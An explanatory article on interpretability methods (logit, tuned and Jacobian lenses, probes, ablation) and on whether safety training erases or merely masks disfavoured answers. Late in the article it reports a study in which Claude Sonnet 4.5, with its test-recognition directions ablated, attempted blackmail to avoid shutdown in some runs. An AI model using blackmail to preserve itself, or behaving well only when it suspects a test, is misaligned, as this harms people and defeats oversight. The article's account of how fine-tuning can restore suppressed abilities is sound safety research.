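# Does safety training remove unwanted computations or mask them? The layer-by-layer evidence

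## How a language model builds an answer and what safety training changes

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers first train it on a very large amount of ordinary writing. They then train it further, partly to follow instructions and partly to make certain outputs rare, such as directions for making a weapon, abuse, or somebody's home address. Safety training is the part meant to make these outputs rare, and we call such outputs disfavoured answers.

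Safety training clearly changes what models output, but it is much less clear whether it also changes the computation that used to lead to the disfavoured answer. Training might remove that computation, or it might leave it in place and add something that keeps the result out of the text, which would mask the disfavoured answer. The user gets the same refusal either way, so distinguishing the two requires examining what the model computes between the prompt and the reply.

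### From prompt to next token

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studies how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, recall facts. Its example prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", which a good model continues with "Apple".

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (the name "Pietro Mennea" becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men", "nea"). GPT-2 and GPT-J have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The model then looks up each token of the prompt in a table to get its vector, a long list of numbers. This vector starts the *residual stream*, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. The number of layers and the length of the vector vary between models. For example, Gaperon, a model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*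 (2026) that uses the common LLaMA design, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers at each position.

A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: each of its units, or heads, adds to the vector at one position a weighted mix of material from that position and earlier ones. The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the residual stream and adds a fixed vector of its own, scaled by how strongly it responded. Written out, the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

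$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is what attention adds and $m$ is what the MLP block adds.

Nothing in that equation overwrites the stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that information a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it by adding its negative. They saw hints that some neurons and attention heads delete information this way.

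In the Beats Music example, the MLP blocks in the early layers add associations at the last token of the subject, "Music". By the upper layers, close to half of the fifty tokens that best match a subject's vector are words related to that subject. Meanwhile, the relation, "is owned by", reaches the last position of the prompt. Attention heads in the upper layers then extract the fitting association, "Apple", from the subject's vector into the last position. Geva and colleagues checked this order by cutting connections. When they stopped the last position from drawing on the subject in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Cutting it off from the other words lowered the probability by 35–45%, and there the effect came from earlier layers. They observed the final extraction step in roughly 70% of predictions, so the model usually produces the answer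 this way, but not always.

After the last layer, a matrix called the *unembedding* turns the final residual vector into one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The model then picks a token, probably "Apple", adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

Because the last vector is a sum, the scores are sums too. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes a token's logit as the sum of contributions from the original embedding, each attention head and each MLP block, ignoring a rescaling step just before the end. If the middle layers contribute +8 to an answer and a late layer contributes −10, the answer ends up improbable even though the model computed it. The architecture allows this, and researchers can look for it by applying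 the unembedding to the residual vector from any layer, which gives a provisional ranking of answers partway through (*KnowledgeDebugger*, 2026). Tools that do this are called lenses.

It is in any case normal for a model to compute things that never reach the page. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Between the prompt and the answer "Austin" they found an internal representation of Texas, a word that appears in neither. When they swapped it for the representation of California, the model answered "Sacramento". (Their method gives satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they try, so this is proof that hidden steps exist and not a count of how common they are.)

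### What the training objectives score

The base model is the model that comes out of pretraining, before any instruction or safety training. Developers differ in what they do to it next, and most publish only part of their method, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints (weights saved at points during training) for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the base stages of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 47 days and everything afterwards took about 9. The later part of training has three stages, and most developers use some version of them.

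In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to predict those responses token by token. For a harmful request, the good response is typically a refusal. The smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model was trained on about 2.27 million prompts at this stage, and about 90,000 of them (4%) came from safety collections.

Then comes preference optimisation, which works from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one not. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

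$$\mathcal{L} = -\operatorname{average}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big), \qquad \Delta_w = \log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}, \quad \Delta_l = \log\frac{p(l)}{q(l)}$$

Here $w$ is the preferred response to a prompt, $l$ is the dispreferred one, and the average is over all the pairs. The probability of a response is $p$ under the model in training and $q$ under a frozen copy from before the stage began, so each $\Delta$ measures how much more probable the training has made that response. The function $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the copy. The loss falls when the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the dispreferred one. The formula depends on the model only through these probabilities.

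In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and something scores them: a second model trained on human preferences, say, or a fixed rule that checks a mathematical answer. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The classic version subtracts a penalty when the model strays from its starting point, but that penalty compares output probabilities as well. (Olmo 3 drops it. Its roughly 100,000 reinforcement learning prompts cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety category.)

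All three objectives score outputs. Training does change the internals, because it can adjust any weight in any layer to improve the score, but no term in these formulas specifically rewards removing the computation that produced the disfavoured answer. A model that computes the answer and then cancels it gets the same loss as a model that never computes it, provided the output probabilities agree. Developers sometimes want masking. For example, Rafailov and colleagues want a model to have information about a misconception that half of all people hold, without asserting it in half of its replies.

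In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared how base models and their post-trained versions store facts. They ran a model on a false statement ("The city of Seattle is in France"), replaced one internal vector at a time with its counterpart from a true statement ("The city of Paris is in France"), and recorded which replacements shifted the model's output towards "true". The results map where the model stores the fact. For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. Vectors from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but vectors from the post-trained model often failed in the base model, so post-training had added new representations and left the old ones usable. These were harmless facts about cities, number sizes and Spanish words, which nobody had trained the models to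 withhold. The result makes a wholesale rewrite of stored knowledge unlikely, but post-training could still affect answers it discourages differently.

*Unlearning* is training meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. The developer supplies a forget set and usually a retain set. Under the strict standard of success, the resulting model must be indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without the forget set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that much of what is called unlearning never attempts this. Some methods lower the probability of certain strings, some scramble the internal vectors, some overwrite one fact with another, and some teach the model to reply that it doesn't know. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes the refusing kind as maximising the probability of a refusal given a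 question about the forget target, which is supervised fine-tuning. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, surveyed the field up to mid-2026, mainly gradient-based methods, and found no family of methods that meets the retraining standard.

### Suppressed, dormant or erased

Suppose safety training has worked and the disfavoured answer no longer appears. There are three states the model could be in.

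The answer may be *suppressed*, meaning that the model computes it during the current forward pass and then keeps it out of the output. Similarly, a receptionist asked for the director's mobile number might recall it immediately but say that the firm doesn't give it out.

The unwanted computation may be *dormant*, meaning that the weights still hold what the answer needs but the current forward pass does not compute it. Similarly, someone may be unable to recall an old telephone number until the first three digits remind them of the rest.

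Or the information may be *erased*, meaning the weights no longer hold it, so recovering it takes as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. A person who has forgotten a childhood phone number this completely needs as many repetitions to relearn it as a stranger would need to learn it.

Masking covers both suppression and dormancy. (The unlearning literature is looser with its words. Shankar and colleagues, for example, apply "behavioural suppression" to methods that stop a model from expressing knowledge, whether or not the answer still forms inside.) The three states predict different observations:

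| State | Intermediate layers on this prompt | Other prompts, or edits to the internal vectors | Brief fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | The answer ranks high at some layer, then drops | Removing whatever pushes it down brings it back on the same prompt | It returns quickly |
| Dormant | No trace of the answer | The right prompt or the right edit can bring it back | It returns quickly, along with related items absent from the fine-tuning data |
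| Erased | No trace of the answer | Nothing brings it back | It returns no faster than in a model that never had it |

Reading the intermediate layers can therefore show suppression directly. If the answer leads the ranking at layer 20 and has vanished by layer 32, the model computed it and something removed it, assuming that the reading picks up something the model really uses. An empty reading is much less informative. Dormant and erased answers both leave the layers blank, because the difference between them lies in what the weights would do under other conditions, and a single pass contains no information about that. To separate them one has to change the conditions, with other prompts, edits to the internal vectors or more training. (The reading may also be blank because the instrument is poor.)

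The scheme fits one-word answers like "Apple" best, but a harmful answer is usually long, and the model produces it token by token. When a refusal begins, the model may well have computed the opening of a compliant reply and suppressed it, but it is unlikely to have computed the seventh step of a recipe. Models do plan ahead a little. Lindsey and colleagues found candidate rhyme words active in Claude 3.5 Haiku before it began the line they would end, though that is only one line of verse. If the weights hold the seventh step, it is dormant when the refusal begins, so the same refusal can involve a suppressed opening and a dormant remainder.

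### Why the same refusal rate can hide a difference

Two models could each refuse 99 of 100 harmful requests on a test, even if one has lost the knowledge needed to answer them and the other still has all of it but refuses because of a small correction in its late layers. People who use the models through a chat window may never notice the difference, but someone who can fine-tune the weights will probably notice it quickly.

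In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model (100 million parameters) on English and Korean text, and a second one, the oracle, on English alone. They fine-tuned the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until almost no gap remained. Then they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, and the formerly bilingual model learned it far faster than the oracle did. A control model, trained from random weights to copy the oracle, learned Korean at about the oracle's pace. The faster learning therefore came from something useful for Korean that remained in the bilingual model's weights but did not show in its outputs. They found the same pattern when they trained a model to forget multiplication and division.

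The experiment used tiny models trained to lose a language or a kind of arithmetic, not chatbots trained to decline requests, so it doesn't estimate how fast a commercial model would return to its old behavior. But the lost ability still came back early, even though the models' outputs had matched the oracle's almost perfectly, which is a far stricter test than a refusal rate.

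## Reading an unfinished answer: lenses and probes

Researchers can't tell which answer a model favours partway through its computation by looking at the raw numbers in its residual stream, so they mostly use lenses and probes. A lens ranks the vocabulary using the residual stream at an intermediate layer. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property, which the researcher chooses in advance. Both make errors, some of which look just like suppression.

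### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in the LessWrong post *interpreting GPT* (2020). It applies the model's final rescaling step and unembedding to a vector from an earlier layer:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual vector at one position after layer $\ell$, $W_U$ is the unembedding, and norm is the rescaling step, which in many recent models divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that decoding $h_\ell$ this way is equivalent to setting the contributions of all later layers to zero.

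On the 48-layer version of GPT-2, nostalgebraist found a typical progression. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, later ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and by the middle layers the eventual answer was usually near the top. One test passage came from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After the words "model with 175", the lens showed "million" at intermediate layers, and then the model settled on a comma. (The paper has "billion".)

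GPT-2 had no safety training, yet "million" still became its top guess and was then replaced. A model's top guess routinely changes between layers, so such a change alone is not evidence that the model was trained to withhold something. To attribute the drop to safety training, one has to show that it is larger than in the base model, or larger than on harmless prompts of the same kind.

It is a little surprising that the lens works. As nostalgebraist notes, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still perform the same computation, and the lens would then return gibberish. Each layer adds to the stream, which makes it easy to keep the same coordinates, and a common training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both discourage such rotations, but neither guarantees that the middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one.

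The lens can also miss information that the model has. In another test, the text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", and GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma". The word became the lens's top prediction only in the last layers, although earlier layers must have carried some record of it.

### A worked example with three tokens

Suppose a toy model has three layers, a residual stream of two numbers, and a vocabulary of "Apple", "Sony" and "Sorry". Its developer has trained it not to reveal who owns Beats Music. The unembedding holds a pair of numbers for each token: (3, 0) for "Apple", (2, 2) for "Sony" and (0, 3) for "Sorry".

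When a user asks who owns Beats Music, the vector after layer 1 is (1, 1). Layer 2 adds (6, 0), which makes (7, 1). The root mean square of 7 and 1 is 5, so the normalised vector is (1.4, 0.2), and the score for "Apple" is 3 × 1.4 + 0 × 0.2 = 4.2. Layer 3 then adds (−6, 6).

| After layer | Residual vector | Normalised | Scores: Apple, Sony, Sorry | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 3, 4, 3 | 21%, 58%, 21% |
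| 2 | (7, 1) | (1.4, 0.2) | 4.2, 3.2, 0.6 | 72%, 26%, 2% |
| 3 | (1, 7) | (0.2, 1.4) | 0.6, 3.2, 4.2 | 2%, 26%, 72% |

The user sees "Sorry", but the lens shows that "Apple" was well ahead one layer earlier, so the model computed the disfavoured answer and then suppressed it.

Because the scores are sums, a related calculation called direct logit attribution can show which layer was responsible. The gap between two tokens' scores is the normalised final vector multiplied by the difference between their unembedding vectors (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026, *Surrogate Fidelity*). For "Apple" minus "Sorry", that difference is (3, −3). With the final divisor of 5, layer 1 (including the initial embedding) contributes 0, layer 2 contributes +3.6 and layer 3 contributes −7.2. These add up to −3.6, which matches the last row of the table (0.6 − 4.2).

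In a real model, a layer can add a large component unrelated to any of the candidate answers. This lengthens the vector, which raises the divisor and shrinks every gap. If the divisor doubled after layer 2, Apple's lead over Sony would fall from 1.0 to 0.5, and the odds from 2.7:1 to 1.6:1, although nothing had acted on "Apple" in particular. Dividing by a positive number never changes the order of the answers, so a fall in rank is better evidence of suppression than a fall in probability.

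### The tuned lens

The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 and much worse on some other models. Belrose and colleagues found that on BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top guess in more than half of the layers was often the input token itself. On GPT-Neo-2.7B they measured its bias, meaning how far it overrates some tokens and underrates others when averaged over a lot of text, and found around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The same measure between the final outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters was 0.0068 bits. This bias is a problem here because a token that the lens always overrates in the middle layers will always seem to become less likely in later ones.

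Their solution, the tuned lens, corrects the vector before unembedding it:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ can rotate and stretch the vector and $b_\ell$ shifts it. Each layer gets its own pair, which stays the same for every prompt. To find them, Belrose and colleagues freeze the model, run it on ordinary text, and adjust $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise

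$$\text{average of}\;\; D_{KL}\big(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)$$

where $p_{\text{final}}$ is the model's actual output distribution and $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another (zero if they are identical). Training starts from the plain logit lens and takes 250 steps.

The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and made better predictions across the models tested. The researchers also checked that it picks up directions the model uses. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, they found the directions that most affected the lens, erased each one from the model's own vector, and compared the effect on the lens with the effect on the model's output. The rank correlation between the two effects was 0.89.

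The lens is trained to predict the final output, which comes after any suppression, so the better it predicts a regular late suppression, the more thoroughly it hides that suppression. In the toy model, layer 3 always adds (−6, 6). A tuned lens for layer 2 can match the output perfectly by leaving $A$ as the identity matrix and setting $b$ to (−6, 6). It then turns (7, 1) into (1, 7) and puts "Sorry" at 72%. "Apple" no longer appears in the reading at layer 2, although the model's vector there is the same as before.

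How much this matters depends on the text used to fit the lens. Belrose and colleagues used text similar to pretraining data, where refusals are presumably rare, so their lenses had little chance to learn them. A lens fitted on thousands of refused requests would have more chance to do so.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built a lens that does not learn to predict the output. Their method starts from a simple thought experiment. Nudge one number in the residual vector at layer $\ell$, let the rest of the model run, and record how much each number in the final vector moves. Repeating this for every number gives a table of rates of change, the Jacobian matrix. It differs from one prompt to the next, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text, and over positions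 within each prompt:

$$J_\ell = \operatorname{average}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompts}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The nudge is applied at position $t$, and $t'$ ranges over $t$ and every later position. The lens therefore shows what the vector tends to make the model say at some point, not only what it will say next. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

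In the toy model, layer 3 adds the same (−6, 6) to whatever it receives, so a nudge to the layer-2 vector passes through unchanged. $J$ is then the identity, and the lens correctly shows "Apple" at 72%. But the Jacobian lens can still hide suppression. Suppose layer 3 instead moves six-sevenths of the first number to the second. The vector (7, 1) still becomes (1, 7), but six-sevenths of any nudge to the first number also moves to the second. $J$ includes that transfer, so the lens shows "Sorry". Averaging $J$ over the text helps in this case. If the transfer happens in only 1% of the text, the average $J$ turns (7, 1) into (6.94, 1.06), and the lens still ranks "Apple" first.

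Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one prompt, the model had to work out "Mars" first to reach the answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but gave meaningless fragments in the layers before 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the depth onward, though "Mars" sometimes appeared lower in its ranking.

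They then assembled six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps and measured how highly each lens ranked those steps. The Jacobian lens did best on all six, and the tuned lens did worst overall, recovering almost nothing on two of them. But the tuned lens was the best of the three at predicting the model's next token, and the Jacobian lens was the worst. In roughly the first third of the layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every prompt, so its predictions at those depths were almost independent of the input.

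Still, the tuned lens's prediction from an early layer does not always match the model's final output. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models misleading prompts that contained worked examples with wrong answers. Accuracy under the tuned lens peaked at an early layer, then fell to chance at the output. Such prompts are unusual in ordinary text, which may be why the lens had not learned to predict the drop.

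The Jacobian lens has limits too. Its readings are noisy in the first third of the model, and Gurnee and colleagues couldn't make sense of some from later layers. It only names single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black". Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large production models and don't know how well their results carry over to small ones. At least one attempt to reproduce the results on a small model failed (*j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*). To get readings longer than a token, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an internal vector in English and another to rebuild the vector from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). These descriptions sometimes include false details.

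### Readings that imitate or hide suppression

If the toy model's first two layers used the two coordinates the other way round and layer 3 swapped them back, the vector for "Apple" after layer 2 would be (1, 7). The logit lens would give "Sorry" a probability of 72% before the swap and "Apple" 72% after it. An observer would conclude that the model had computed a refusal and then suppressed it, when only the coordinates had changed.

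The internal geometry of real models drifts with depth, though less neatly than a swap of coordinates, and Belrose and colleagues found that it often changes sharply at the final layer. This drift can have a large effect on readings. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested lenses on prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and counted how often each ranked the right token first. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens did so 26.0% of the time and a tuned lens 69.8%. Using only the logit lens would have led a reader to underestimate how much of the answer was already there.

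The last layer of a Qwen model gave a more extreme result. At layer 27 the logit lens scored 0.002, or 0.2% of the geography prompts, and the tuned lens scored 0.576. Someone who plotted only the logit lens would have seen correct answers build up and then vanish right at the end, which is what late suppression should look like. Billa attributes the drop to a mismatch in normalisation. A cheap safeguard is available here, because the logit lens on the finished output of the last layer must by definition reproduce the model's own answer. If the two disagree, something is wrong with the measurement. (On Gemma, the tuned lens did not remove the drop at the last layer, and Billa suspects that this layer represents things differently.)

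Words from the prompt can also appear in the middle layers without being part of any answer. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude models to copy an unrelated sentence while ignoring some concept. The concept appeared in the Jacobian lens more often than when the prompt gave no such instruction, and just mentioning it could have almost as much effect as asking the model to concentrate on it. So if a user asks about a poison by name, and that name appears in the middle layers before a refusal replaces it, it may only be there because it was in the question. A token that belongs to the answer but isn't in the question is much better evidence of an unfinished answer.

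A lens can also miss information that the model is using. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage that called for a past-tense verb. When asked for the next word, the model got the tense right, but "past" never appeared in the lens. "Past" did appear when the model was asked when the events took place. The model was using the tense in both cases. A lens is more likely to detect a disfavoured answer than a grammatical category, because the answer is a word the model could say, but the lens might never show the knowledge behind that answer.

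### A base model's lens on its safety-trained version

If researchers fit a tuned lens to a safety-trained model, it may learn the suppression they are looking for. They could instead use the base model's lens, since the base model has not learned to refuse. In the toy example, suppose layer 3 of the base model adds nothing. The base model's lens for layer 2 then makes no correction, and it gives "Apple" at 72% for the safety-trained model's layer 2 vector. The safety-trained model's own lens gives "Sorry" for the same vector. The difference shows what the later layers have learned to add.

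This works only if the earlier layers still use the same coordinates after training. Belrose and colleagues tested this with LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. They applied the LLaMA lens to Vicuna, replacing only the unembedding with Vicuna's own. On ordinary text, the LLaMA lens's predictions were at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than those of a lens fitted to Vicuna. On a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, they found no significant difference. These results agree with Du and colleagues' finding that a base model's internal vectors almost always worked in its post-trained version.

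I would not rely too heavily on this result, though, because an average over whole conversations could hide a mismatch at the few tokens where a refusal begins.

 It is one pair of models, and Vicuna's training was for chat in general.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to a post-trained production model and its base model. In one prompt, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain is gone. While the post-trained model was still reading that sentence, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". At the same word in the base model, it showed "pain", "now" and "feels". Post-training had added an assessment of danger well before the reply began, so looking for the effects of safety training only in the last few layers could miss some of them.

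### Probes and their controls

A linear probe is the simplest kind of classifier. It multiplies each number in the residual vector by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{property present}) = \sigma(w \cdot h_\ell + c)$$

The researcher collects examples with and without the property, records the model's internal vectors for them, fits the probe's weights $w$ and constant $c$ on part of the data, and tests the probe on the rest. This does not change the language model. A probe can find information that does not correspond to any token, which a lens would miss, but the researcher has to know what to look for and supply the right labels.

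The probe may learn the task itself from those labels. Billa trained a more flexible, nonlinear probe on Gemma-2-2B's vectors for the geography prompts, and it reached 100% accuracy, while Gemma itself answered only 60.1% of those prompts correctly. This gap is consistent with Gemma holding more geography than it puts into its answers, but also with the probe picking up some geography from its training labels.

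In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to deal with this. Suppose the real task is to predict a word's part of speech from its vector. For the control, the researcher assigns each word a fixed random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe can succeed only by memorising which word got which label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. If a probe scored 95% on the real task and 90% on the control, most of its accuracy could come from memorisation. The same 95% would be much stronger evidence that the vectors encode part of speech if the control score were 40%.

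For safety training, another useful control is a model that never had the hazardous knowledge. If a probe recovers the answers to hazardous questions equally well from that model's vectors, the answers come from the wording of the questions or from the probe's own training. The logit lens avoids this problem because it has nothing to train. The tuned lens is trained, but to match the model's output rather than the right answer, so it is unlikely to learn facts the model lacks.

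Even a probe that passes its controls shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Billa found that a linear probe could classify a concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, yet adding the corresponding direction at early layers had no effect on the output. The model might still use the early information along some other direction. A successful probe on a refusing model is therefore evidence that safety training didn't erase the information, but it doesn't establish that the model was about to give the answer.

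### Changing the vector and watching the output

To find out whether the model uses something, researchers change it and see what happens. There are three common ways to do this:

- *Steering* adds a direction $v$ to the residual vector, scaled by a chosen strength: $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$.
- *Ablation* removes a direction. If $v$ has length 1, the simplest version is $h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot v)\,v$.
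- *Activation patching* replaces a vector, or part of one, with its counterpart from a run on a different prompt.

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" ranked high in the Jacobian lens readout. They swapped the soccer component of the vector for an equal amount of the rugby component, and the model said "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, swaps like this put the new word among the model's top five outputs 88% of the time, which shows that the model was using the components identified with the lens to answer.

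But the same kind of experiment cannot show that a disfavoured answer survived safety training, because the researcher supplies the answer. Adding enough of the rugby direction makes a model output "rugby" whether or not it was already representing rugby. Adding the "Apple" direction to the toy model would make it output "Apple" even if it had learned nothing about Beats Music. A convincing test has to change something that does not itself contain the answer, such as removing what layer 3 adds in the toy model. The vector then stays at (7, 1) and "Apple" comes out at 72%, so the knowledge must have come from the model.

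Ablation may give the later layers a vector unlike anything they normally receive, and if the model then produces something strange, that mismatch may be the cause. Belrose and colleagues reduce this risk by setting a direction to its average value instead of zero, or by replacing it with its value from another, randomly chosen input. Ablating random directions of the same size is a sensible further check, since it shows how much any disturbance of that size would change the output.

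An ablation by Gurnee and colleagues shows that behavioural tests can miss part of why a model behaves well. They placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It did so in none of 180 runs. The Jacobian lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model read the scenario, so they ablated the directions for those words, none of which concerned blackmail, and ran it again. The model then said it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still refrained in the other 167, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so recognising the test accounted for only part of its good behaviour.

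## Answers that form in the middle layers and are pushed down near the output

If safety training suppresses an answer without removing it, a lens should show the answer rising in the middle layers and dropping in the last few. Researchers have found this pattern in several models, mostly when a prompt misled or restricted the model. None of the experiments below tested refusals learned in safety training, but they show how a late drop happens and what besides suppression can cause one.

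### False examples in the prompt

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave language models a list of labelled examples followed by a new item to label. The tasks included judging sentiment and sorting news by topic. The labels in the list were either all correct or consistently swapped, so that, for example, every positive text was labelled "negative". With 40 examples in the prompt, GPT-J was 28 percentage points less accurate when the labels were false.

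They then read GPT-J's answer at each layer with the logit lens. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were true or false. On all but two datasets, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14. Accuracy kept improving with true examples and got worse with false ones. On thirteen of the fourteen datasets, the answer at layer 16 was more accurate than the model's final answer.

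To find out which late components did the damage, they set the outputs of everything after layer 16 to zero, and then did the same for the attention heads alone and the MLP blocks alone:

| Removed from GPT-J after layer 16 | Accuracy with false labels | Accuracy with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Attention heads only | 47.6% | 64.5% |
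| MLP blocks only | 38.0% | 65.8% |

The attention heads account for nearly all of the effect. Halawi and colleagues also identified five heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class. Removing those five narrowed the gap between true and false examples by 38.9% on average, while removing five random heads barely helped. The effect is not always this large. In GPT-NeoX, removing the late layers raised accuracy with false labels by less than one point.

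The five heads promote the false label. On a toy dataset, they raised its score by 6.5 more than the correct label's. The correct label therefore lost mainly because the false label's score rose past it, not because its own score was pushed down. Both cases look the same on a plot of probabilities, which must add up to one, so it is worth checking the individual scores before calling a drop suppression.

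This result is also about false examples, not safety training. Eight of the eleven models had only been pretrained, and the three instruction-tuned ones behaved similarly.

### Telling a model not to use a word

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studied a case closer to a refusal, where the model has to withhold an answer it would otherwise give. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 2,500 questions twice, once normally and once with an added instruction not to use the expected word. Each question had a one-word answer, such as the capital of France.

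Rana calls the probability of the word without the instruction $P_0$, and sampled 16 answers to each question with the instruction. When $P_0$ was below 0.2, the model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples. When $P_0$ was 0.8 or higher, it did so in 44%. The fitted curve is

$$P(\text{violation}) = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0)$$

which rises from about 5% at $P_0 = 0$ to about 45% at $P_0 = 1$. It describes the average well, but individual questions vary a lot around it.

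For the lens readings, Rana counted a question as a success if the model's most likely answer avoided the forbidden word, and as a failure otherwise. The model has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. The word had almost no probability in any condition up to layer 21, then its probability rose quickly. Without the instruction, the curves for successes and failures of equal $P_0$ were nearly identical. With the instruction, the word's probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell in the successes, while it kept rising in the failures.

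These are the figures at the last layer for the questions with $P_0$ of at least 0.8. The last two columns show how much the layer's MLP block and attention added to the word's score when the instruction was present:

| Outcome | Questions | Probability without instruction | Probability with instruction | MLP block | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 465 | 0.93 | 0.22 | +9.7 | −1.2 |
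| Failure | 438 | 0.94 | 0.86 | +12.4 | −0.8 |

Rana checked for every prompt that the lens at the last layer reproduced the model's output, so this is not the last-layer artefact described earlier. The first version of the paper applied the final normalisation twice at that layer, but Rana corrected this and reran all the experiments. The probabilities are for the first token of the forbidden word. Other words may share that token, so the probability of the whole word is lower.

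The toy model in the previous section suppressed "Apple" by subtracting from its score. In Qwen, attention also subtracts from the word's score, but only by about one point, and the MLP block adds far more than that even in successful runs. At this layer, successful runs differ from failed ones mostly because the MLP block promotes the word less. In successful runs, the word's probability falls near the output while its score is still rising, so either other words' scores must be rising more or the final rescaling must be flattening the differences between the scores.

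An activation patching experiment gives better evidence about where the suppression happens. Rana took the residual vector at the answer position from the run without the instruction and put it into the run with the instruction, after one layer at a time. The remaining layers then ran as usual and could still read the instruction from other positions. In the successes, replacing the vector after layer 25 or any earlier layer raised the word's probability by at most 0.07. Replacing it after layer 26 raised it by 0.24, and after layer 27 by 0.38. Layer 27 is the last, so 0.38 is the full difference between the two runs. The small effect at layer 25 shows that the last two layers removed most of the word's probability even when the vector entering layer 26 came from the run without the instruction.

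The instruction raised the probability of the forbidden word in 27% of the failures, compared with 13% of the successes.

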